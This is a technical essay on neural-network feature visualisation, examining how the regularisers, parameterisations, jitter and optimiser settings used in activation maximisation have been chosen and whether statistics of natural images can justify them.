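# Theoretical justification for the tuned settings of neural network feature visualisation

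## What feature visualisation computes and what the user must choose

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for studying neural networks that recognise images. The researcher picks one part of a trained network, such as a single neuron or the output for the class "bell pepper", and runs a program to build an image that strongly activates that part. The image serves as evidence of what the part detects. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) compares the method with 1950s experiments in which Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat and found a brain cell that fired for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations.

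With an artificial network, calculus gives the direction in which to change the image, so the user doesn't need to try pictures one at a time. However, this calculation alone produces unreadable pictures. Readable ones depend on the settings, which are all the choices the user must make besides the network and the part under study. Researchers picked most of these settings by looking at the results, and they disagree about whether theory could supply them instead.

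### From an image to an activation and back

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over this grid. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products, and replaces negative sums with zero. Pooling layers shrink the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The last layers combine what remains into one score per class. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) visualised a network with five convolutional layers, the first with 64 filters and the other four with 256 each, and 1,000 class scores. Training on 1.2 million labelled photographs had fixed its weights.

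A neuron's activation is the output of one filter at one position. A channel consists of one filter's outputs at all positions. Here, a "unit" is whatever the researcher visualises: a neuron, a channel, a class output, or a direction in a layer's activations (a weighted mixture of its channels). Let s(x) be the activation of the chosen unit on the image x. Since the weights no longer change, s depends only on x.

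Activation maximisation, which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2009, is the search for the image with the highest s(x). No formula gives that image directly for a deep network, so the usual procedure starts from random noise and climbs in small steps:

x ← x + η∇s(x)

The gradient ∇s(x) contains one number for every colour value of every pixel, which measures how much the activation would rise if that value rose slightly. Backpropagation computes all of these numbers in one pass. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, but feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. The user must choose the step size η, and Nguyen and colleagues note that researchers do this empirically. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) lists the stopping rule alongside the step size as a choice that comes with any gradient method.

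### What the bare search finds

The activation rises as intended, but the image does not look like anything recognisable. Nguyen and colleagues show the result of such a search for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a standard classifier. The image activates the output strongly and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees coloured static. The problem is high-frequency noise, meaning brightness that flips from one pixel to the next. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) got noise even with a carefully tuned learning rate in *Feature Visualization*, the article that set the standard for the field. Very long runs revealed some of what the unit detects, but the noise still dominated.

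Such images are closely related to adversarial examples, which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. These are photographs changed almost imperceptibly, by maximising the network's error, so that the network gives the wrong label. An adversarial search starts from a photograph and the bare search from noise, but both follow gradients with nothing to keep the image natural. Olah and colleagues trace part of the noise to layers that skip or pool pixels. More recently, *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that maximising the objective alone often produces high-frequency artefacts. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualises units of image-generating diffusion models, the search for every test channel ended in high-frequency noise unless it began from an image the model had already generated.

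The search that produced the static did well by the formula's standard, since s(x) is high. Whatever makes the picture readable has to come from outside the formula, so the settings need their own justification.

### Four kinds of setting

A regulariser is a penalty R(x) on unwanted images. The search now maximises

s(x) − λR(x)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Simonyan and colleagues used the sum of the squared pixel values. Its effect is easy to work out for a unit that merely takes a weighted sum of the pixels, s(x) = w·x. Without the penalty every step adds more of the pattern w and the image grows brighter for ever; with it, the best image is w/(2λ). In this simple case λ sets the contrast and leaves the pattern alone. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so λ can also affect which pattern the search reaches.

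Total variation is a regulariser aimed at noise. It compares each pixel with its neighbours to the right and below, and adds up the differences over the whole image:

R(x) = Σ [(x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))²]^(β/2)

The penalty is zero for a flat grey image and large for static. The user must also choose its exponent, β. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) used the penalty to reconstruct photographs from a network's activations. The textbook value, β = 1, left spikes in the images. Raising β to 2 removed the spikes but washed out the edges, because it penalises sharp changes more than gradual ones. Along a row of pixels, a rise of ten grey levels adds 10 to the penalty at β = 1, whether it happens in one jump or in ten steps of one level. At β = 2, the single jump adds 100, while the ten steps still add 10. The objective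 in *SALVE* (2025) still uses this penalty, combined with the squared-pixel penalty.

A parameterisation is the set of variables in which the program writes the image during the search. If a function g turns the variables z into the image x = g(z), the search moves z:

z ← z + η∇s(g(z))

with the gradient now taken in z. The variables can simply be the pixels. The common alternative is Fourier coefficients. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped waves, from broad ones that span the whole picture to stripes a pixel wide. Each coefficient holds a magnitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where its crests lie). The transform loses nothing, so any image is still within reach and the objective is the same as before. What changes is the route. When g multiplies z by a fixed matrix A, a small step moves the image by ηAAᵀ∇s(x) instead of η∇s(x), and a matrix that shrinks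 the fine waves makes them grow slowly. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) adds that a search with many possible end points may arrive at a different one.

Transformation robustness means changing the image at random before each step, usually by shifting, scaling or rotating it:

x ← x + η∇s(T(x))

with a new random transformation T every time. Over many steps the search climbs the average activation of all these altered copies. A pattern of one-pixel stripes that excites the unit only in exact alignment gains little from that average. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, tried small random shifts, known as jitter, on the "tree frog" output of the classifier AlexNet, and obtained larger and crisper structures.

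The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into steps, together with its learning rate, the number of steps and the starting image. Most current work uses Adam. This rule keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and apart from small corrections it moves each variable by

z ← z + ηm/√v

so that variables with large and small gradients take steps of similar size. Plain gradient steps need more care. Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, began with a step size of 5 for the network VGG19 and 60 for ResNet50, and ended at 0.02 in the last stage for a third network, DenseNet121.

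The boundaries between the four kinds are not sharp, as blurring shows. The program can blur the image with a filter G after every step, x ← G(x + η∇s(x)). Baust and colleagues show that this amounts to a penalty on squared brightness differences, so it is effectively a regulariser. The program can instead blur only the gradient, x ← x + ηG(∇s(x)). Each update then passes through the filter once, whereas with image blurring the first update of a 160-step run passes through it 160 times. Fine detail can still build up under gradient blurring if the gradient keeps pointing towards it. Olah and colleagues therefore class gradient blurring as a preconditioner, a transformation of the gradient that changes the direction and speed of the search but not the objective.

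### From weak to strong regularisation

Olah and colleagues order the options from weak to strong regularisation, using the term loosely to include random transformations. The weakest option is the bare search, which produces adversarial noise. Penalties on high frequencies, such as total variation and blurring, are stronger, and transformation robustness is stronger again. Learned priors are stronger still. They use a second network, trained on real images, to steer the search towards images that resemble its training data. The strongest option involves no synthesis and uses dataset examples, which are the real images in a dataset that activate the unit most.

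Each approach has a drawback. Penalties on high frequencies suppress real edges along with the noise. A learned prior gives the most photographic results, but makes it unclear which parts of the picture came from the network under study and which from the prior. Dataset examples can include things that merely appear alongside what the unit detects. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a unit fires for a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone cannot settle whether the bird or the branch is responsible. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the same tension, in which pursuing activation alone risks noise and pursuing naturalness alone risks generic images that don't reflect the unit.

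The range is useful for ordering regularisers, and it places jitter somewhere between total variation and a learned prior. But it has no unit of measurement, so it can't be used to calculate how much jitter is equivalent to a given amount of total variation, or which point on the range a given study should use.

### The 2017 recipe, number by number

Olah and colleagues published the settings behind most of their images, which they made with GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. The program stores the image as Fourier coefficients with decorrelated colours. At each step it converts the coefficients to pixels, adds a border, shifts, rescales and rotates the image, shifts it again and crops the border. It then measures the activation and uses the Adam optimiser to update the coefficients.

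| Setting | Value | Reason in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 2,560 | None |
| Adam's learning rate | 0.05 | None |
| Padding | 16 pixels | Avoids artefacts at the edge; none for the width |
| First jitter | Up to 16 pixels | Small transformations work well; none for the size |
| Scale factor | 1, 0.975, 1.025, 0.95 or 1.05 | As for jitter |
| Rotation | Whole degrees from −5 to 5 | As for jitter |
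| Second jitter | Up to 8 pixels | As for jitter |
| Frequency scaling | Equal energy at all frequencies | Decorrelated variables make the search easier |
| Colour scaling | From colour correlations in the training set | Decorrelated variables make the search easier |

The first seven rows contain 21 numbers, or nine if the scale factors and the angles are each reduced to a limit and a spacing. The article derives none of these nine values, though some have a plausible rationale. A unit that detects horizontal edges would lose its stimulus if the image turned by 90 degrees, so a narrow limit on rotation makes sense, but the same reasoning would allow a limit of 3 degrees or 10. The padding is as wide as the first jitter, which looks deliberate, but the two jitters together can shift the image by 24 pixels. Olah and colleagues observed that plain gradient ascent was still improving as they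 multiplied the number of steps, so the step count can determine which image the reader sees as well as how long the computer runs.

The two scalings in the last rows are better justified. The red, green and blue values of a pixel in a photograph tend to rise and fall together. "Feature Visualization" measures this correlation in the training set and uses the Cholesky decomposition to obtain colour variables without it. Anyone with the same photographs can repeat the calculation and get the same matrix. The frequency scaling can also be based on a measurement, since it evens out the difference in energy between the broad waves in photographs and the fine ones, which carry far less. The paper offers decorrelated and evened-out variables only as "a good first guess".

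The 2017 recipe omits some values that anyone rebuilding it must choose. Lucent, an open-source library for feature visualisation, fills the padding by mirroring the image by default, with flat grey among the alternatives. Its default run is 512 steps, a fifth of the published figure. The code in a personal blog, *Feature visualisation More!*, sets the size of the starting noise to 0.1 and the exponent for how fast the scaling falls with frequency to 1. Other users keep the scheme but change the values. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) pairs the Fourier and colour variables with 2,048 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, a fiftieth of the recipe's rate. That rate may well be right for a different network, but the recipe gives readers no way to work it out.

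### What "justified" can mean

A request to justify the learning rate or the 16 pixels can mean three different things, and answering one may not answer the others.

Justifying a setting can mean showing that its value follows from the stated aim. Simonyan and colleagues wanted a picture of one class only, so they maximised the class's raw score rather than its probability. The network computes the probability by comparing that score with the scores of all other classes, so the probability can rise merely because the other scores fall. The researchers also tried maximising the probability and found the results less striking, but their reasoning doesn't depend on that comparison. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a researcher who wants to see what is unique to a unit should maximise the probability instead. Hartebeest and impala are antelopes that look alike, so an image that maximises the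 raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the score for "impala" as well. Both arguments are valid, but an argument of this kind can be no better than the aim it starts from, and much of the literature on feature visualisation leaves the aim vague.

It can also mean that a measured quantity predicts the value. The best early example is the penalty strength of Mahendran and Vedaldi. They scaled the main term of their objective to lie roughly between 0 and 1, and wanted each penalty to be of similar size for an image with a natural range of brightness. For an image of H by W pixels this gives a total variation strength of about

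λ ≈ σ^β / (HW(aB)^β)

Here σ is the average norm (overall magnitude) of natural images in a training set, B = 128 is the limit of the pixel range, and a is the typical difference between neighbouring pixels as a fraction of B. λ can therefore be calculated before seeing any results, but not every input is measured. The paper suggests 1% for a only as an example of a small fraction, although a could also be measured in photographs. At β = 2, changing a to 2% would divide λ by four. The paper claims only to give a reasonable starting point and leaves the optimum to cross-validation (trials on held-out data).

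Finally, it can mean that the value passes a test that does not depend on how the image looks. The value's origin doesn't matter, so a setting found by trial and error can pass and a carefully derived one can fail. Baust and colleagues reconstructed photographs from one network's activations and gave the reconstructions to a network with a different architecture. If the second network still classified a reconstruction correctly, they concluded that it had kept the important information. The idea is sound, but it relies on an original photograph to supply the right answer, and a picture built to excite a neuron in a middle layer has no such original. Agreement between networks is also weaker evidence than it appears. Szegedy and colleagues found that a barely visible perturbation that misleads one network can also mislead another trained on different photographs, so noise that carries over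 between networks could pass the test too.

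## How the settings have been chosen in practice

The 2017 recipe leaves most of its numbers unexplained, which is common. Researchers usually explain why they include a regulariser, and sometimes why it should weaken during the run, but they rarely explain the values they chose.

### A search judged by eye

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, searched for settings that work well together on a network nearly identical to AlexNet. They used four regularisers, each of which alters the image after a gradient step:

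- Decay multiplies every pixel value by 1 − θ, which stops a few extreme pixels from dominating. It has the same effect as the squared-pixel penalty, with θ = 2ηλ, so its strength depends on the step size as well as on λ.
- Gaussian blur removes fine detail. The user chooses its width and how many steps pass between blurs.
- Norm clipping sets the faintest pixels to zero, up to a chosen percentile, so that the background stays empty.
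- Contribution clipping does the same to the pixels that matter least to the activation. Measuring this exactly would take one run of the network for each of the image's 51,529 pixels, so the program estimates it by multiplying each pixel's values by their gradients.

Each regulariser has a plausible purpose, but together they require choosing five numerical settings. Some regularisers, when applied too strongly, made the search fail or the images harder to interpret. The researchers therefore tried 300 random combinations of settings, reviewed the resulting images and kept four combinations that they thought complemented each other.

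| Combination | Decay θ | Blur width | Steps between blurs | Norm clipping (percentile) | Contribution clipping (percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 90 |

Yosinski and colleagues judged C, which uses neither form of clipping, the best single choice. B has 3,000 times as much decay as C. Under B, an image loses 30% of its strength at every step, so less than 3% of an early change survives after ten steps. Under C, about 90% survives after a thousand steps. Both combinations passed the same inspection, so inspection did not settle even the order of magnitude of the decay. The images also differ in style. A shows scattered important regions, B fine detail and C broad patterns. Yosinski and colleagues suggest looking at all four together, which is sensible but amounts to conceding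 that no single combination is correct.

If the combinations can be ranked, 300 independent draws have about a 95% chance of including one from the best 1% of the range searched (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). This result depends on the choice of range and on the ranking, which here was the researchers' opinion of how recognisable the images were.

That standard works best for class outputs, where a viewer knows what the picture should show. The paper illustrates the four combinations with one such output, "gorilla". The researchers then used C for units in all eight layers, including hidden units whose role nobody knew in advance. The search provides no evidence that a setting that makes gorillas recognisable also suits an unknown unit in the third layer, though it may. Alongside their hand-picked examples, the researchers published an image for every channel of the five convolutional layers, so readers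 can see the failures too.

### Different settings, similar pictures

A year later, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) compared regularisers from earlier papers on a similar network: Gaussian blur, a penalty on large pixel values, total variation, jitter, and a prior built from small patches of photographs. Total variation alone gave "fairly good visualizations", and adding jitter did not visibly improve them. Blur did as well as total variation when combined with jitter and a gradually shrinking blur radius.

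The evidence for this is thin. The supplement shows example images but omits the "extensive preliminary" experiments behind the finding about total variation. Nguyen and colleagues call their overall ranking of methods subjective and invite readers to judge for themselves. They took their example classes from earlier papers, so they could not pick ones that favoured their own methods. Using "total variation alone" also involved further choices. After each gradient step, a separate routine ran 100 iterations to find a nearby image with less total variation. The researchers preferred this arrangement because it gave slightly better results.

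If total variation alone, total variation with jitter, and shrinking blur with jitter all look equally good, then looking at the images can't identify the right combination. Jitter and total variation may partly substitute for each other, since both discourage fine patterns. That would explain why Mahendran and Vedaldi found jitter helpful while Nguyen and colleagues gained nothing from adding it, and how the 2017 recipe could rely on jitter without listing a total variation penalty. However, images of similar quality need not be equally accurate about what the unit detects, and the 2016 comparison did not test their accuracy.

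The same paper contains a much more elaborate example of tuning. Activation maximisation tends to fill an image with repeated fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. In preliminary trials, heavy smoothing produced one blurry object in the middle, so the researchers built a five-phase schedule that starts with this blurry object and sharpens it. Over the first three phases, of 150 steps each, the learning rate falls from 11 to 6 to 1 and the smoothing parameter rises from 0.001 to 0.08 to 2 (in their formula a larger value means less smoothing). The canvas grows by 20% between phases. The last two phases, of 30 and 10 steps, sharpen the centre and balance it with the edges.

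The researchers explain that smoothing must weaken for detail to appear, and that smaller steps make new fragments less likely. These reasons support the direction of the changes, but not the specific values 11, 6 and 1. The schedule also favours a single central object, because the training photographs usually contain one, so a lone milk can in the result is poor evidence that the unit responds more strongly to one milk can than to several.

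They chose the starting image for another of their methods in a similar way. The search begins from an average of 15 photographs, because 15 worked better than 1, 50, 100 or 200. The paper does not show that comparison either, and they left most values between 1 and 50 untested.

### Step sizes for three networks

Baust and colleagues showed how much a setting can vary between networks when the unit and the method stay the same. They visualised the "daisy" output of three classifiers, enlarging the image twice during the search and keeping the smoothing filter at 9 × 9 pixels.

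| Network | Original scale | Enlarged to 1.1 | Enlarged to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 100 steps, size 5 | 50 steps, size 2 | 10 steps, size 1 |
| ResNet50 | 160 steps, size 60 | 60 steps, size 20 | 16 steps, size 5 |
| DenseNet121 | 100 steps, size 5 | 60 steps, size 0.05 | 8 steps, size 0.02 |

The paper gives these values without explaining the differences. Some difference is to be expected with gradient ascent. If one network's activations are ten times larger than another's but otherwise identical, its gradients are also ten times larger, so it needs a tenth of the step size to follow the same path. The size of activations depends on the architecture and on training, so no raw step size can be right for every network. The objective also includes a normalising constant that the paper describes only as "appropriate", and changing this constant would change the required step size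 in proportion.

A conversion factor for each network would not account for the whole table, because the three schedules are not proportional to one another. VGG19 and DenseNet121 both start with a step size of 5, but at the second scale their step sizes differ by a factor of 40. From start to finish, the step size falls fivefold for VGG19, twelvefold for ResNet50 and 250-fold for DenseNet121. Either the gradients change size differently as the three searches proceed, or the researchers preferred the images those schedules produced.

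Any universal value would therefore have to apply to a normalised quantity, such as the fraction by which the image changes at each step. Adam partly achieves this normalisation, because it cancels any constant factor in the gradient. The table shows that Baust and colleagues chose different values for the three networks. They do not report running all three with the same schedule, so the table doesn't show how well a shared schedule would have worked.

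The paper's reconstruction test used 300 steps of size 20 for both VGG19 and DenseNet121. With total variation, DenseNet121 correctly classified 44.0% of the images reconstructed from VGG19, whereas VGG19 correctly classified only 5.9% of those reconstructed from DenseNet121. The paper relates the gap to VGG19 being relatively shallow. The step size may also have contributed by suiting VGG19 better, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

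### From photographs to brain scans

Most of these settings come from work on photographs, and other kinds of image may need different ones. Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022), in *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, trained small networks on magnetic resonance scans of the brain. One network classified scans by sex. Two others detected soft-edged circles or sharp-edged squares that the researchers had added to about half of the scan slices.

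The researchers tried five random transformations (changes of brightness, rotation, translation, resizing and cropping) and two smoothing methods, and compared the results by eye. Rotation, translation and resizing all left artefacts at the edges of the image. The first smoothing method, a switching bilateral filter, is meant to smooth noisy pixels while preserving edges, but its effect was too drastic. The researchers suggest that the low pixel values in the background of the scans may be responsible. The second method, total variation, had a gentler effect. They kept the coefficient of a further penalty at 10 throughout and give no reason for this.

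In this study, "jitter" meant random changes of brightness rather than the usual small shifts. The program transformed the image only at every 50th step of a 256-step run, or about five times in all. Transformation robustness depends on far more altered copies, so the trials give little evidence of how the standard technique would perform on scans.

Eitel and colleagues had to test the techniques again before adopting them, and found that at least one suited the new images badly. They did not show that the complete set of techniques used for photographs fails when applied unchanged.

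The researchers had added the artificial marks themselves, so they knew what the images should show, which is unusual. The network trained on squares produced squares and rectangles, and the one trained on soft circles produced rounded patterns with softer edges. This match is better evidence than a pleasing picture. For sex classification, the images from the higher layers remained hard to interpret. The researchers mention the smaller dataset and harder task as possible causes, and suggest that other combinations of regularisers might help. Because they did not know what these images should show, they could not tell whether the network or the settings were at fault.

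### What recent papers report

Two recent studies apply feature visualisation to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that represents a layer's activations as a longer or cleaner list of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. In both studies, the unit being visualised is one of these features.

*SALVE*, from December 2025, visualises features of the classifier ResNet-18. The program pads the image by 16 pixels and jitters it by 8, the same values as the padding and second jitter in the 2017 recipe. The paper gives only symbols for the strengths of its two penalties and the ranges of scaling and rotation, and describes the number of steps only as fixed. It justifies the penalties with the usual general reasons and describes the transformations as "inspired by prior work". By contrast, the appendix gives numbers for the autoencoder's learning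 rate, batch size and sparsity penalty.

The omission does not seriously weaken the paper's conclusions, because the images are not its only evidence. For example, weakening the feature linked to "church" reduced the network's accuracy on churches to nearly zero without affecting most other classes. But a reader cannot tell from the paper whether the golf-ball texture in one of the images depends on the penalties.

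Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, give far more detail. They trained their classifier on over 100,000 microscope images of neurons grown from the cells of healthy people and people with Parkinson's disease. The three channels of each image show stained nuclei, mitochondria and lysosomes instead of red, green and blue. The search optimises Fourier coefficients over 2,048 steps of Adam, with rotations of up to 15 degrees and scaling between 0.9 and 1.1. It penalises the size of the Fourier coefficients and the absolute values of the pixels, each with a strength of 0.0001.

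There are reasons for several of these choices. The pixel penalty promotes dark backgrounds. The program limits pixel values to between −3.5 and 3.5 to keep the image within the range used in training. It also replaces the autoencoder's on-off gates with smooth ones, because a hard gate provides no gradient for the search. These reasons don't explain why both penalties should be 0.0001. Using the same value for both doesn't make them equally strong, because they apply to different quantities.

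The initial learning rate is 40, which is 800 times the rate in the 2017 recipe, although both use Adam and Fourier coefficients. The difference in practice may be smaller, because many programs divide by the number of pixels when they turn coefficients back into an image. A 128 × 128 image has 16,384 pixels, so under that convention a change of 40 in one coefficient alters each pixel by only a few thousandths. Readers can't compare learning rates between papers without knowing how the software scales the transform.

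Park and colleagues used several values for two settings instead of fixing each at one. They ran each feature with every combination of four exponents (0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6), which set how strongly finer waves are scaled down, four jitter sizes (4, 8, 12 and 16 pixels) and three random starts, giving 48 images per feature. They said they did this to control how coarse or fine the picture looks. Relative to a wave that crosses the image once, a wave with 32 cycles is scaled down to a quarter at the lowest exponent and to 1/256 at the highest.

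A grid like this is more informative than a single polished image, because a pattern that appears across all the exponents is less likely to be caused by any one of them. But the paper describes no score for comparing the 48 images. For the autoencoder itself, by contrast, the researchers varied the size and sparsity penalty and reported five measures for each version, including its reconstruction error and the accuracy of a simple classifier using its features.

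## The view that the settings are assumptions about natural images

Settings can be based on measurements of photographs instead of being judged by the pictures they produce. On this view, a regulariser is an assumption, made before examining the network, about which images are plausible, so its form and strength should come from the statistics of real images.

### Penalties as probabilities

The view rests on an identity. Exponentials preserve order, so the image that maximises s(x) − λR(x) also maximises

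exp(s(x) − λR(x)) = exp(s(x)) × exp(−λR(x))

If this expression has a finite total over all images, dividing by that total gives a probability density, and the regularised search looks for the density's highest point. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* states the result in this form and treats the factor exp(−λR(x)) as a stand-in for an image prior, the distribution of images one would assume without knowing anything about the unit.

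Every penalty therefore implies an assumption about images, even if the user did not intend one. The squared-pixel penalty assumes that each pixel value is an independent draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance 1/(2λ). Typical images from that distribution look like static, so the assumption is false for photographs. Total variation uses a better assumption, that neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. If p(x) is the true distribution of natural images, the ideal penalty is −log p(x), which leaves the user no choice about its form.

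Mahendran and Vedaldi explain that a prior is needed because training shapes a classifier's responses to natural images but leaves its responses to other images more or less unspecified. The structured noise in adversarial examples is very unlikely to occur in a photograph, so a good prior would keep the search away from it. Since nobody can write down p(x), the distribution of natural images, they used simple penalties as proxies for it.

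### From a power law to a penalty

One statistic of photographs is simple enough to give a penalty by hand. As a standard approximation, the power (squared Fourier magnitude) of the waves in a photograph falls as 1/k², where k is the number of cycles across the image. Suppose that natural images are Gaussian with this spectrum. If X(k) is the Fourier coefficient at frequency k, and c is a constant that sets the overall contrast, then

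p(x) ∝ exp(−½ Σ |X(k)|² / (c/k²))

and taking the negative logarithm gives the penalty

−log p(x) = (1/2c) Σ k²|X(k)|² + constant

Taking the gradient of a wave with k cycles multiplies its amplitude by a number proportional to k, and so its power by a number proportional to k². Adding up the squared brightness gradient over the whole image therefore gives the same sum, apart from a constant factor. The Gaussian model thus leads to the squared-gradient smoothness penalty, which is total variation with β = 2.

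At equal magnitude, the penalty on a wave with 64 cycles is 64² = 4,096 times the penalty on a wave with one cycle. In a program that uses differences between neighbouring pixels, the ratio is about 3,100 for an image 224 pixels wide, because these differences underestimate the slope of fine waves.

The derivation also implies that the exponent for the frequency scaling in the 2017 recipe should be 1, the value in the blog code. With that exponent, the program stores each coefficient as z(k) and divides it by k to make the image, so a squared penalty on z is the same as the penalty above. On this view, Park and colleagues, who tried four exponents, could have calculated the exponent from the measured spectrum of their microscope images. However, the 2017 recipe includes the scaling without the penalty, so it does not impose this prior.

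A unit that takes a weighted sum of the pixels shows what the prior achieves. Let W(k) be the Fourier coefficients of the unit's pattern of weights. Under the squared-pixel penalty the best image was the pattern itself, with λ setting only the contrast. Under the Gaussian prior it is

X(k) = cW(k) / (λk²)

which is the same pattern with its fine waves scaled down. This looks like a distortion, but it has a precise meaning. In a Gaussian world, it is the average of all the images that produce a given activation, so the picture shows what natural images that excite this unit have in common. No other setting discussed so far has such a clear interpretation, although it holds exactly only for a linear unit.

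### Which statistic to match

Different measurable properties of photographs lead to different penalties. The Gaussian model reproduces the power spectrum but not the distribution of differences between neighbouring pixels. In photographs, most of these differences are tiny and a few, at the edges of objects, are very large. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that penalties with β below 1, known as hyper-Laplacian priors, match this distribution better.

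They nevertheless chose a β above 1, because a lower value would have made the spikes in their images worse. At β = 0.5, the penalty is √10 ≈ 3.2 for a single jump of ten grey levels but 10 for ten steps of one level, so sudden jumps are penalised less than gradual changes. The penalty also grows with the length of the boundary where the jump occurs, so it is smallest when the jump surrounds a small area. Pooling layers pass on only some values, so the search can produce the activations it needs with isolated bright dots at those positions and leave the rest of the image flat.

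So the better-matched statistic gave the worse picture. A defender of the view can reply that the fault lies with a prior that treats every difference separately, and that a fuller prior would include the fact that photographs rarely contain isolated dots. This reply is reasonable, but it means that matching any single statistic is not enough. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose which statistic to give up by looking at the reconstructions. Their β = 2 agrees with the Gaussian derivation, but they chose it to remove spikes, not to fit a power spectrum.

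### An activation has no natural scale

Even a perfect prior p(x) would not determine λ, the relative weight of s(x) and log p(x), because s(x) is not a log-probability. If all the weights leading into a hidden unit are multiplied by ten and the weights leading out of it are divided by ten, a network that uses the usual rule of replacing negative sums with zero still gives every image the same class scores. But the unit's activation is now ten times larger, so the same prior has a tenth of its former influence on the visualisation, and λ must change by a factor of ten to compensate.

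Statistics of photographs can't remove this ambiguity, since the photographs haven't changed. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces the free multiplier with a target for the average activation, which is easier to understand but still has to be chosen.

There is one exception. A classifier's output probability for class c is a probability, and Bayes' rule gives

log p(x | c) = log p(c | x) + log p(x) − log p(c)

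The last term does not depend on the image. Maximising the log of the class probability with the penalty −log p(x) and λ = 1 therefore finds the most probable image of that class, if the network's probabilities are accurate. This is a reason to prefer the probability over the raw score that Simonyan and colleagues used.

Setting λ = 1 would probably produce disappointing pictures with the Gaussian prior, whose most probable image is flat grey. Suppose the network gives each of 1,000 classes an equal chance on a grey image. Complete certainty in one class would raise its log-probability by ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, so the best image's log-density under the prior can be at most 6.9 below that of plain grey. A typical photograph in the same model is about 75,000 below, which is half of its 150,528 pixel values (224 × 224 × 3). A drop of 6.9 allows only a single wave 3.7 standard deviations from its mean,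 or a few weaker ones. Getting anything as detailed as a photograph would require a much smaller λ, which the derivation does not justify. Part of the problem is searching for the peak of the density, so some researchers prefer to sample from it.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) provides some evidence of how λ behaves in practice. The method starts from a photograph instead of noise and exaggerates whatever excites the unit. Its penalty is the distance between the new image and the original photograph, measured in the activations of an early layer. This penalty has to be balanced against an activation, as a prior on natural images would, though it is not one. The researchers passed 50 random photographs through two classifiers, InceptionV1 and VGG11. They pushed each photograph towards the class with the second-highest score, with λ ranging from one-millionth to one million.

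At very small λ the result looked the same as with no penalty, and at very large λ the photograph did not visibly change. Changing λ made a visible difference only between these extremes, in what the paper calls the "sensitive region". This region's location differed considerably between the two networks and much less between photographs, as one would expect if λ mainly converts between the scales of the activation and the penalty.

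The researchers also suggest a way to find the region without looking at images. The program measures the distance from the original photograph at both extremes of λ, then searches for a value that gives a distance in between. The user would still have to choose a position between the two measured limits, but would no longer have to choose a raw number. A test on two networks is small. To compare layers and parameterisations, the researchers generated images at six values of λ between 0.05 and 10 and kept the most natural-looking.

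### Setting strengths in advance

Mahendran and Vedaldi had found a partial solution to the scale problem in 2014, for the task of reconstructing a photograph from its activations. Let Φ₀ be the activations that the photograph produced and Φ(σx) the activations of the reconstruction. The variable x has a norm of about 1, and σ, the average norm of natural images, restores a normal range of brightness. The main term of Mahendran and Vedaldi's objective is

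‖Φ(σx) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖²

If every activation becomes ten times larger, the numerator and denominator both grow a hundredfold and the ratio stays the same. The known activations of the original photograph serve as a unit of measurement, which is missing when the aim is simply to excite a neuron.

The reasoning that gave the strength of total variation also covers a second penalty, which keeps brightness in range by adding up the sixth powers of the pixel values. Its strength is

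λ ≈ σ⁶ / (HWB⁶)

for an image of H by W pixels with brightness limit B. A pixel halfway to the limit then contributes 1/64 as much as a pixel at the limit, and a pixel at twice the limit contributes 64 times as much. As a prior, this says that all brightness values within the range are about equally likely and that values far outside it almost never occur. The exponent of 6 is a choice, but any fairly large exponent would express the same idea.

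The formula for total variation is more sensitive to its inputs. At β = 2 it simplifies, because σ²/HW is the average squared departure of a pixel from the mean. For a greyscale image

λ ≈ (typical departure from the mean / typical difference between neighbours)²

so the size of the image drops out. Suppose that pixels typically lie 50 grey levels from the mean. The paper's example value for the neighbour difference, 1% of 128 levels, is 1.28 levels, which gives a λ of about 1,500. Yet the paper illustrates the effect of the penalty with strengths of 0.5, 5 and 50. To arrive at 5, neighbouring pixels would have to differ by about 22 levels, or 17% of the limit. A measurement on photographs could show which figure is closer. Without one, the formula can miss the useful range by a factor of hundreds.

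Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2015 paper extends the method to activation maximisation. The main term is then the activation divided by a constant Z, and there is no perfect match at which it equals zero. A second constant, C, weights this term against the penalties. The researchers report that they could keep every parameter except C fixed across all the visualisations and image representations they studied. The representations ranged from HOG, a hand-designed summary of edge directions, to very deep networks.

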